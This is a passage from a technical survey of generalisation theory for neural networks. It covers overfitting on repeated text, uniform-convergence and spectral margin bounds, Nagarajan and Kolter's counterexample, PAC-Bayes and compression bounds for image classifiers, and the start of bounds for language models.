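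Masked diffusion models change the input even more. They learn to fill in hidden tokens using the visible text on both sides, with a different random selection of tokens hidden each time. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained models with 470 million weights on a total of 32 billion tokens, repeating smaller corpora different numbers of times to reach that total. With ordinary next-token prediction, the models overfitted at about 32 repetitions but not at 16 or fewer. Adding the diffusion task prevented overfitting even at 128 repetitions.

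Diffusion delays this problem but does not prevent it. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that the validation loss of diffusion models also falls and then rises. In their fit, the best number of epochs is proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the amount of distinct text and N is the size of the model. Ten times as much distinct text therefore multiplies the best number of epochs by about 2.5, and a model ten times as large divides it by about 3.5.

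### Rising validation loss and better answers

Developers also judge language models by downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Performance on these tasks can keep improving while validation loss rises, as the multiple-choice results in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* showed. One of the paper's examples is a next-token model with a billion weights, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens.

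After the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both the correct and the incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, but faster on the incorrect ones. Suppose the loss on a correct answer goes from 2.0 to 2.6 nats while the loss on the most likely wrong answer goes from 1.9 to 2.8. The model now answers correctly a question it used to get wrong, even though it gives the correct answer a lower probability than before.

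The paper's explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about some stretches of text. It suggests that overconfidence about inessential tokens does little harm to generated text. That would fit its finding that when models were trained on repeated Python code, their validation loss began rising early, but their coding scores usually declined only later. Fitting a temperature at every epoch would test the explanation. If the rescaled validation loss kept falling, overconfidence would account for the whole rise in the original loss.

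The improvement eventually ends. In Kim's experiments, scores on downstream tests also began to worsen, after about twice as many epochs as it took for validation loss to start rising. Samuel and Charpentier's next-token model, trained on 128 repetitions of its data, learned quickly at first but then lost much of its average score on nine tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* also reports that increasing next-token models from 1 billion to 8 billion weights worsened their test scores when they were trained on the same billion tokens 96 times.

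Validation loss is still useful for comparing models. Among Kim's models, including the averaged ones, those with lower validation loss made fewer errors on downstream tests. Within a single run, the best stopping point depends on how people will use the model. The epoch with the lowest validation loss gives the best probabilities without any rescaling, but a model that only has to choose between answers may benefit from more training.

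## Uniform convergence: bounds that cover every network in a class

The experiments on repeated text needed held-out data to show where test loss began to rise. Most attempts to bound test loss using only the training data rely on uniform convergence, which means that training and test loss are close for every model in a class at once.

### One collection of unlucky samples

Let H be a class of models, and write L(h) and L̂(h) for the test and training loss of a model h, as before. With m training examples and a failure probability δ, the uniform convergence bound for H is the smallest ε such that

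Pr[ |L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the draw of the training sample. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a small ε, because only a few unlucky samples produce a training loss far from the model's expected loss. But different models have different unlucky samples. If 1 per cent of samples are unlucky for each of 1,000 models, the average sample is unlucky for ten of them, and there may be no sample on which all 1,000 training losses are accurate. Uniform convergence requires that the samples that are unlucky for at least one model have a total probability of at most δ.

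Because the definition uses an absolute value, it limits how far training loss can be above or below test loss. A guarantee about test loss needs only the limit on how far training loss can be below it, but the standard proofs give both.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because a line can divide three points in all eight possible ways if they are not in a row, but no four points allow all sixteen. For a class with VC dimension d and m training examples, the penalty is of the order of √(d/m), which is small only if m is much larger than d. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) cites, for comparison, a nearly tight result that d is roughly P·L·ln P for a network with P weights in L layers. Li and Xu trained a ten-layer network with 8.4 million weights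 on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Its VC dimension is about 1.3 billion, so the penalty is about 150, whereas the gap between its test and training error was 0.019.

Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs. Each example's loss is multiplied by a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the complexity is the expected value of the highest average that any model in the class can reach. With high probability, test loss is at most training loss plus twice this complexity and a small extra term. If the loss counts errors and the class can fit every possible labelling of the inputs, some model errs on exactly the examples with sign +1, which are about half of them. The complexity is then ½ and the penalty is 1, as large as an error rate can be. The random-label experiment showed that ordinary image classifiers come close to this case.

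### Penalties that depend on the trained weights

After Zhang's experiment, theorists looked for penalties that depend on the trained weights, since such penalties can differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. The usual method sorts networks into classes by the size of their weights, proves uniform convergence for each class, and combines the results with a union bound. After training a network, one can measure its weights and use the penalty for the smallest class that contains it.

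In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound of this type. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network and every positive margin γ:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ‖X‖·C/(γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m)

C = s(1)·s(2)·…·s(L) × [(b(1)/s(1))^(2/3) + … + (b(L)/s(L))^(2/3)]^(3/2)

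Here s(i) is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the logits can change when the input changes by a given amount. This product appears because the proof replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest one on a finite list, and each later layer can magnify the resulting error by up to its spectral norm. The union bound then has to cover only the networks built from matrices on the list.

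The sum in square brackets measures how far the weights lie from reference values chosen before training, such as zero. b(i) is the sum, over all units in layer i, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If no input is longer than B, ‖X‖ is at most B√m and the middle term is at most B·C/(γ√m), so the penalty shrinks like 1/√m when C and γ are fixed.

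Dividing by γ accounts for the scale of the logits. If the reference for the last layer's weights is zero, multiplying those weights by 10 multiplies both C and every margin by 10, so a γ ten times larger gives the same bound as before. For a given network, a larger γ shrinks the middle term but raises the first, because fewer training examples reach the required margin.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested these ideas on an AlexNet without regularisation. The product of its spectral norms kept growing after its test error levelled off, and dividing by the margins cancelled this growth. The normalised margins also correctly showed MNIST to be much easier than CIFAR-10, but they made CIFAR-100 with true labels look about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

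Li and Xu computed this measure for MNIST networks of seven widths and got values between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶, roughly a million times the VC dimension. A bound that is far too large could still be informative if it rose and fell with the test error.

### More data, larger bounds

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether such bounds fall as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using one image per update. To make the networks comparable, they stopped each run when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. They then evaluated Bartlett's bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues.

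Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell by 63 per cent and the bounds grew almost fivefold. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, which outweighed the √m in the bounds' denominator. The distance of the weights from their starting values also grew, at least as fast as m^0.4. A VC bound, which depends on the number of weights, shrinks like 1/√m for a given network, so using the norms of the weights instead made the dependence on data worse.

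The bounds did better in some other settings, but they never kept up with the test error.

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batches of 1 | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 |
| Depth 5, batches of 32 | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.07 |

With 16,384 training images, smaller batches lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. Small batches make the updates noisier, which seems to improve prediction and also move the weights further from their initial values.

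The norms also grew at least as fast as m^0.3 when Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on squared error, which finite weights can minimise. This suggests that the growth doesn't happen just because larger weights can always lower cross-entropy. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that covers the same experiments, found no strong evidence for another possible cause, that the logits have sharp peaks around the training examples. Such peaks would make training margins much larger than test margins even if the decision boundary were simple.

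### A classifier that fails when its noise is reversed

These results might only mean that nobody had found the right norm. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed a problem in which every two-sided uniform bound fails. It has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each input has two parts:

- The signal x₁ has a few coordinates and always equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m.
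- The noise x₂ has D coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. Its squared length is therefore about 32.

The classifier computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and predicts the sign of the result. Its weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step that increases y times the output on every training example. This gives

w₁ = 2m·u and w₂ = y(1)·x₂(1) + … + y(m)·x₂(m)

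The signal weights point in the right direction. The noise weights are the sum of the noise in the training examples, with signs given by the labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates. The margin of an example is y times the output. The signal contributes 2m·u·2u = 4 to every example's margin. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to w₂, so its contribution averages zero, with a standard deviation of 32·√(m/D) = 1. On a training example, w₂ includes that example's own noise, which adds the squared length of that noise, about 32. Margins are therefore about 36 on training examples and about 4 on new ones.

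If we reverse the noise in the training set, replacing every x₂ with −x₂ but keeping the signals and labels, each example's own noise contributes −32 instead of 32. The margins are then about −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The table treats the output as the difference between two logits.

| Data | Typical margin | Error rate | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 36 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
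| New examples | 4 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| Training set with noise reversed | −28 | 100% | 28 |

The reversed set is not an unusual sample. The noise distribution is symmetric about zero, so a set and its reversal are equally probable. This makes any two-sided uniform bound vacuous:

1. The bound may leave out a collection of unlucky samples with total probability δ, which Nagarajan and Kolter take to be at most ¼.
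2. Reversing the noise does not change probabilities, so samples whose reversals are in that collection also have total probability at most δ. For at least half of all samples, the bound must therefore hold on both the sample and its reversal.
3. For almost every sample S, the classifier trained on S has a tiny test error ε and gets every example in the reversed set S′ wrong. Some S therefore has this property and also belongs to the half in step 2.
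4. The bound covers every classifier in the class on every sample it does not leave out. It must therefore cover the classifier trained on S when the sample is S′. That classifier's error on S′ is 1 and its test error is ε, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

The class in this argument contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, and they all predict well, so knowing more about the training algorithm cannot shrink the class enough to help.

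The same reasoning applies if each classifier has its own penalty, as in the description-length bound derived from Hoeffding's inequality, because that inequality limits deviations in both directions. For most training samples, the penalty must be close to 1, so any code fixed in advance needs at least about 2.9 bits per training example to describe the classifier. Setting w₂ to zero would give a much simpler classifier that predicts at least as well. A bound on that classifier could be small, but it would not by itself apply to the original.

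### The same failure in a trained network

Real inputs may not have coordinates that are pure noise, so Nagarajan and Kolter's next experiment used points spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre in 1,000 dimensions. One class lay on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs to minimise cross-entropy, again until 99 per cent of the training points had a margin of at least 10. As the training set size m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

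They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. Because the points are spread evenly, the moved points are also an ordinary sample from the same distribution. The network misclassified all of them, even when there were 60,000. Near a training point, the decision boundary bulges so far outwards or inwards that the closest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Around random new points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres.

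This part of the argument relies on measurements of a trained network, since nobody has a formula for its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general have decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but fluctuate on a small scale around the training examples. They add that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

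### One-sided bounds and PAC-Bayes

On the reversed set, training error is far above test error, which is harmless in practice. A one-sided bound only has to limit how far test error exceeds training error, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to such bounds. For the classifiers in their example, a one-sided uniform bound is trivially small, because none of them has a test error above ε. But this argument defines the class by its low test error, which is what the bound is supposed to prove. A useful one-sided bound would need a class defined another way, for instance by the norm of the weights.

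Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds are in effect two-sided, although they look one-sided. Such a bound first limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average training error and the average test error of networks drawn from some distribution. This divergence is small only when the two errors are close, whichever is larger. Theorists must then turn this result into a bound for the single trained network, and Nagarajan and Kolter examine two ways of doing so.

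One is to add the amount by which random changes to the weights alter the network's error. In the linear example, the resulting bound is at least 0.22 − ε. This does not make the bound vacuous, since guessing between two classes has an error rate of 0.5, but it stops the bound from approaching zero as data accumulate. The other is to choose changes so small that they hardly affect the margins, which gives a vacuous bound of at least 1 − 3.5ε. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that no other method would be truly one-sided. Their argument does not cover PAC-Bayes bounds on the randomly drawn networks themselves.

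### Changing what has to converge

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, prove uniform convergence for a stand-in instead of the trained classifier. If h is the trained classifier and q the stand-in, the expected gap is

E[L(h) − L̂(h)] = E[L(h) − L(q)] + E[L(q) − L̂(q)] + E[L̂(q) − L̂(h)]

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In the worked example, q could be the classifier without noise weights. It makes no errors on training or new data, so the last two terms are zero. The first term is 0.003 per cent, the share of new examples on which the noise outweighs the signal.

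Negrea and colleagues obtain their own stand-in for a similar problem by discarding a few bits of information about the training sample. For linear regression with more weights than examples, they use the solution that training would have found with noise-free labels. In each case, they must show separately that the trained model predicts about as well as the stand-in, so uniform convergence provides only part of the explanation. The method is also harder to apply to a deep network, whose weights are not already separated into signal and noise.

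Another option is to compare only models that fit the training sample perfectly. The classifier trained on S is then excluded when the sample is S′, because it gets S′ wrong. *Does any of this stuff even work?* (2022), a University of British Columbia lecture by Danica Sutherland, describes a success with this approach in linear regression with normally distributed inputs, where it can explain why the perfect fit with the smallest norm approaches the best possible loss despite noisy labels. Ordinary uniform convergence over all models of limited norm cannot explain this. However, the proof relies heavily on the normal distribution and, to a lesser extent, on the model being linear.

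### Norm-based bounds in 2026

Bazinet and colleagues describe norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, and in some cases impossible to compute. One attempt to improve them, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), measures the weights of networks with one hidden layer from their starting values instead of from zero. The starting weights can be much larger than the changes training makes to them, so this can remove much of the bound's penalty for large weights. But in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the distance from the starting weights grew with the amount of data, which is a reason for caution.

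Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, refine Neyshabur's version of the spectral bound. Neyshabur's proof adds random noise to the weights, using the same amount for every weight, and requires that the logits change by less than a quarter of γ at least half the time. Yi and colleagues allow more noise in weights that have less effect on the output, which lowers the penalty. Their bounds are at least comparable to the earlier ones and in some cases tighter. They still use margins to turn a bound for noisy networks into one for a single network, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's example this method gives a bound of at least 1 − 3.5ε.

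Li and Xu give each trained network its own complexity, based on how many directions the features in each layer effectively use. (A layer's features are the values its units compute.) Roughly, their bound on the gap is

√( [(d(0) + d(1))·r(1) + … + (d(L−1) + d(L))·r(L)] / m )

where d(l) is the number of units in layer l, d(0) is the number of input coordinates, and r(l) is the effective number of directions in the values that enter layer l. In their widest MNIST network, the last layer receives 4,096 values per image, but these effectively vary in only 14 directions.

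This complexity fell from 64 million to 48 million as the MNIST networks grew from 64 to 4,096 units per layer, while the VC dimension rose more than twentyfold. The gap in error rates showed no clear trend on MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the complexity fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, and the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The penalties are still vacuous, because dividing the complexity by the number of training images and taking the square root gives about 28 for the widest MNIST network and 7 for the deepest ResNet. Li and Xu have also not proved that trained networks meet the condition on the features needed to compute the bound from the training data alone.

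### How much of learning theory the result refutes

In a 2026 LessWrong post, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC argued that Zhang's random-label experiment had effectively ended the attempt to explain deep networks with classical generalisation bounds. A commenter objected that a standard 2014 textbook already contained two approaches that avoid the problem, PAC-Bayes and penalising complex models more than simple ones. On this view, Zhang's experiment only showed that theorists still had to find the right measure of complexity. Wilson likewise accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, but holds that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds have explained generalisation for decades.

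LawrenceC soon withdrew the part of the criticism that concerned mean-field theory, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Mean-field theory studies infinitely wide networks whose features still change during training. Related work led to a practical method for choosing training settings on a narrow network and reusing them on a wider one. This work is closer to what Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which is a theory that describes the training process, the hidden representations and the final weights. But LawrenceC still considered the results of Zhang and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches.

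That verdict is too strong for PAC-Bayes. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns bounds on the trained network itself, and their survey of earlier work lists non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for MNIST and ImageNet. Those bounds apply to networks modified by adding noise to the weights and, for ImageNet, also by compression. Wilson's position also has a weakness, because a short description of a modified network explains only why that network predicts well. Someone still has to show that the original does too, as with the noise weights in the linear example.

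## PAC-Bayes bounds for image classifiers

The prior-weighted bound includes a penalty based on ln 1/P(h), so the prior must give the individual network h positive probability. A continuous prior over real-valued weights gives every individual setting of the weights probability zero, which makes the penalty infinite. A PAC-Bayes bound avoids this by applying to a distribution over networks rather than a single network. In 2017 this approach produced the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

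### The theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound uses two probability distributions over all possible weights. The prior P is chosen before the data are seen. The posterior Q is chosen after training and may depend on the data in any way, so it need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the network's test and training error, averaged over the draws.

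The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = average of ln[q(w)/p(w)] over weights w drawn from Q

where q and p are the probability densities of Q and P. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q simultaneously:

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m

On the left, kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The bound on test error is the largest L(Q) that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find numerically. Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², there is also a simpler but weaker form:

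L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + Δ·√([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/(2m))

Δ is again the range of the loss. Bazinet and colleagues credit this version to David McAllester, with a later improvement by Andreas Maurer. If Q puts all its probability on one network h from a list, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)). The bound is then the prior-weighted bound with an extra ln(2√m) under the square root. This extra term is about 6 nats for 50,000 images.

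The proof has four steps.

1. For one network h fixed in advance, L̂(h) is usually close to L(h). The expectation of exp[m·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))] over training samples is at most 2√m.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from P. This average therefore exceeds 2√m/δ in at most a fraction δ of samples.
3. For any function f of the weights, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Taking f = m·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) shows that its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ). This holds for all Q at once, so training may choose Q after seeing the data.
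4. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the average errors is at most the average of the divergences.

### Why a wide region costs fewer nats

Suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region of weight settings. Inside the region, q is p divided by the region's prior probability, so KL(Q‖P) is the logarithm of one over that probability. Doubling that probability lowers KL(Q‖P) by 0.69 nats, while shrinking the region to a point makes the divergence infinite.

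Normal distributions give the same result. For a single weight, let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the posterior have mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

KL = ½(s² + μ² − 1 − ln s²)

With μ = 1, a weight's KL divergence from its prior is 0.50 nats at s = 1, 2.31 at s = 0.1 and 6.91 at s = 0.001. Once s is small, each tenfold reduction in s adds another 2.30 nats. A weight whose posterior equals its prior contributes nothing to the KL divergence.

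If the weights are independent, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is the sum of the divergences for the individual weights. For example, a network might have a million weights, of which 2,000 must be near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the rest can vary as freely as under the prior without affecting any prediction. The total divergence is then about 4,615 nats. With 50,000 training images, no training errors and δ = 0.01, the square-root form bounds the test error at 21.5 per cent and the kl form at 8.8 per cent. If all million weights needed the same precision, the divergence would be 2.3 million nats and both bounds would be vacuous. A low bound therefore requires a wide region of weights with low training error, often called a flat minimum.

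The choice of Q trades training error against divergence from the prior. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that minimises m·H(L̂(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖P), where H is the entropy of a coin whose probability of heads is the training error L̂(Q). Setting λ = 1 gives a form of Bayesian prediction, but it overfits noisy labels. If some distribution close to the prior has a test error of 10 per cent, the rule's test error can in the worst case approach 28 per cent, however large the training set. Letting λ grow roughly in proportion to √m avoids this.

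### The first non-vacuous bound

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 versus digits 5 to 9. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 images for 20 epochs, then looked for a distribution around the trained weights that would give a low bound.

The posterior gave each weight its own normal distribution. The prior was also normal, centred on the random weights from which training started. Those weights do not depend on the data, and centring the prior on them makes the KL term in the bound depend on how far each weight moved during training, not on its size. The prior's variance was chosen from a list fixed in advance, and a union bound accounted for the choice.

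A second round of training then minimised the bound. At each step, the program drew weights from Q, measured how the loss on the training images changed with the means and variances, and adjusted both to lower the sum of the loss and the square-root penalty. Because the error rate has no useful slope, Dziugaite and Roy replaced it during this training with cross-entropy in bits, which is never smaller than the error rate. After 200,000 steps, they estimated the training error from 150,000 draws of the weights and applied the kl form of the theorem. The table shows some of their results. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent.

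| Hidden layers | Weights | Original network: test error | Randomised network: training error | Randomised network: test error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

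In the first row, the divergence averages about 0.01 nats per weight, so most weights can vary almost as much as under the prior. The square-root form would give a bound of about 24.5 per cent instead of 16.1. The largest network in the table has five times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 6 percentage points higher.

On random labels, the square-root penalty alone was 1.352, more than any error rate can be. No valid bound could guarantee a low test error here, because the test error on random two-way labels is one half. For the same reason, the theorem implies that a randomised network that gets only 11.2 per cent of 55,000 such labels wrong must almost always have a divergence of at least 18,800 nats. The networks trained on true labels fitted them better with less than half that divergence. Given Zhang's experiment, a useful penalty has to show this kind of difference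 between true and random labels. The optimiser still did badly on random labels, since it could have lowered the bound to about 50 per cent by giving up on fitting them and moving Q back towards the prior.

The guarantee covers the error rate of the randomised network, which made nearly twice as many test errors as the original. It is also loose, whereas a bound computed from 10,000 held-out images would be only about half a percentage point above the measured error.

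### Compression at ImageNet scale

Guessing on ImageNet gives an error rate of 99.9 per cent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for realistic ImageNet architectures by compressing trained networks with existing methods. Compression can remove many weights and round the rest to a few values, which shortens the network's description. The bound applies to the error rate of the compressed network with random noise added to its weights.

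A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 megabytes at 32 bits each. Suppose a compressed version misclassifies 40 per cent of the 1.28 million training images. With the kl form of the bound, the bound on its error rate is below 99.9 per cent only if its description is shorter than about 800 kilobytes, and reaches 70 per cent only if the description is cut to about 44 kilobytes. A bound can therefore be non-vacuous on ImageNet and still give very little information about how well the network predicts.

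A network can also be easy to compress because of how it was trained. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, which Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) wrote before their work on language models, uses training in a low-dimensional subspace. The weights are

w = w₀ + A·v

where w₀ is the random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a short list of numbers. Training changes only v. A program can regenerate w₀ and A from a short seed, so the description has to include only v, rounded to a few possible values. If v has 1,000 entries with 16 possible values each, it takes at most 4,000 bits, however many weights the network has. With 50,000 images, the square-root penalty is then about 17 percentage points.

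This bound is also on the error rate, but for a network trained under the restriction. The paper reports that networks trained on structured data are much more compressible than people had realised. It argues that compression alone can explain many of their generalisation properties, though others dispute this.

### Priors learned from part of the data

A prior centred on a random starting point contains no information about the images, so a posterior centred on a good network may have to lie far from it. Centring the prior on a network trained on part of the data brings the two closer. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues used such priors for randomised networks and also bounded cross-entropy, using clamped probabilities.

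The kl form is especially helpful for cross-entropy. If the classifier gives every class a probability of at least 0.0001, the loss cannot exceed 9.21 nats, and dividing it by 9.21 puts it between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Suppose the average training loss is 0.4 nats, the divergence is 5 nats, and the bound is computed from 10,000 images with δ = 0.01. The square-root form gives a bound of 0.65 nats, but the kl form gives 0.51, because losses near the cap must be rare when the average is so low.

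In 2026, Bazinet and colleagues used Pérez-Ortiz's method and a later version of Lotfi's subspace method, pretraining on part of the data in both cases. Each compressed network consists of a pretrained network and a small, compressed adapter.

| Dataset and method | Share of data for pretraining | Cost of later training | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, randomised | 20% | 4.7 nats | 0.82% | 2.28% |
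| MNIST, compressed | 20% | 40 bytes | 0.89% | 2.45% |
| CIFAR-10, randomised | 60–70% | 1.6 nats | 11.33% | 14.04% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 50% | 30 bytes | 14.95% | 20.15% |

These bounds are much closer to the measured errors than those of 2017, but nearly all the learning took place during pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the divergence of 1.6 nats is much smaller than the term ln(2√m/δ), which is about 10. The bound is therefore almost the same as one from held-out images, and it gives little insight into why the pretraining generalised. In the compressed case, the settings with the best bound used an adapter so small that it improved the pretrained network little, if at all.

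### Bounds for the network in use

Most people use one fixed network, not a randomised or compressed one. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) claim to bound the error of 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, some with more than 600 million weights. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and compute a penalty from the number of training images in each. For a ResNet-50 with a training error of 13.1 per cent and a test error of 23.9 per cent, their bound is 49.8 per cent when they place the regions at random.

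This bound cannot be valid for trained networks. With random regions, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because it depends on neither the network nor the labels. In Zhang's experiment, an Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels had a training error of 4.8 per cent. The same penalty would bound its test error at about 41 per cent, but it was actually 99.89 per cent. One step of the proof fixes the trained network and then mistakenly treats the training examples as new, independent draws. Because the penalty is constant, the bound has the same correlation with test error across networks, 0.79, as training error alone.

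Other work starts from a valid bound on a randomised network and tries to remove the randomness. One option is to take a majority vote of all the networks in Q. The vote can be wrong only if at least half the networks are wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1 per cent therefore becomes 32.2 per cent. In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) obtain bounds for single classifiers that are up to twice as tight as common alternatives, though sometimes the classifiers are less accurate. But according to Bazinet and colleagues, the method does not work for randomised neural networks with more than two classes.

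Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead consider the network whose weights are the average of Q, which we can call w̄. With L now standing for any loss, its test loss is exactly

L(w̄) = L̂(w̄) + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + J

J = [L(w̄) − L(Q)] − [L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q)]

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first square bracket. The remaining term, J, measures how differently randomising the weights affects test loss and training loss, and is zero if the two effects are equal. For smooth networks, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound J using the slopes and curvatures of the logits with respect to the weights, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. The result can apply to cross-entropy without smoothing or clamping. They compare bounds numerically for linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, and use CIFAR-10 to test a regulariser based on the theory.

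The method that Bazinet and colleagues used for their ResNet-18 works for any network. If f is the network in use and h is the second network, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or the two disagree, so

test error of f ≤ test error of h + share of new images on which f and h disagree

Measuring the disagreement between the network in use and a second network requires new images but no labels. With a compressed second network, the error bounds for the network in use were 3.45 per cent on MNIST and 35.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with measured errors of 0.50 and 5.84 per cent.

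The method is loose when h is much less accurate than f, because an image that f gets right and h gets wrong counts twice, once as an error of h and once as a disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the compressed network h had a test error of 14.95 per cent, about 9 points higher than that of f, the network in use, so the two must disagree on at least about 9 per cent of images. Even with unlimited data, the method could not have given a bound below about 24 per cent, the sum of h's error and this minimum disagreement.

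For smoothed cross-entropy, the bounds with a compressed second network were 0.18 nats on MNIST and 1.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.30 for guessing. The disagreement is now the average difference between the two networks' losses, and measuring it requires labelled images that neither network has trained on. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images for this. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same images could directly bound the smoothed cross-entropy of the network in use, at about 0.15 nats above its average loss on them.

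## Compression bounds on the cross-entropy of language models

Generalisation bounds are harder to obtain for language models than for image classifiers. The tokens in a document depend on one another, the loss on a token has no upper limit, and many models have billions of weights, which take many bits to describe. Prediction smoothing puts an upper limit on the loss. Progress since 2024 has come from counting more examples and finding shorter descriptions of the models.

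### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues applied the prior-weighted bound by treating each document as one example, with its loss averaged over its tokens. They used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents.

The main model was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With smoothing of α = 0.1, its loss can vary over a range of 13 nats. Storing one bit per weight would give a penalty of about 30 nats, whereas uniform random guessing has a loss of only 10.8 nats. To keep the penalty to 4 nats, the full description of the model must fit into 2.2 million bits, or one bit for every 57 weights.

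Rounding the weights of a finished model cannot save that much, so Lotfi and colleagues restricted the training itself. Their method, SubLoRA, combines LoRA adapters with the subspace training they had used on image classifiers, in which only a short list of numbers changes:

1. The change to each trained weight matrix has to be the product of two thin matrices, as in a LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, thin matrices of rank 4 contain 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.
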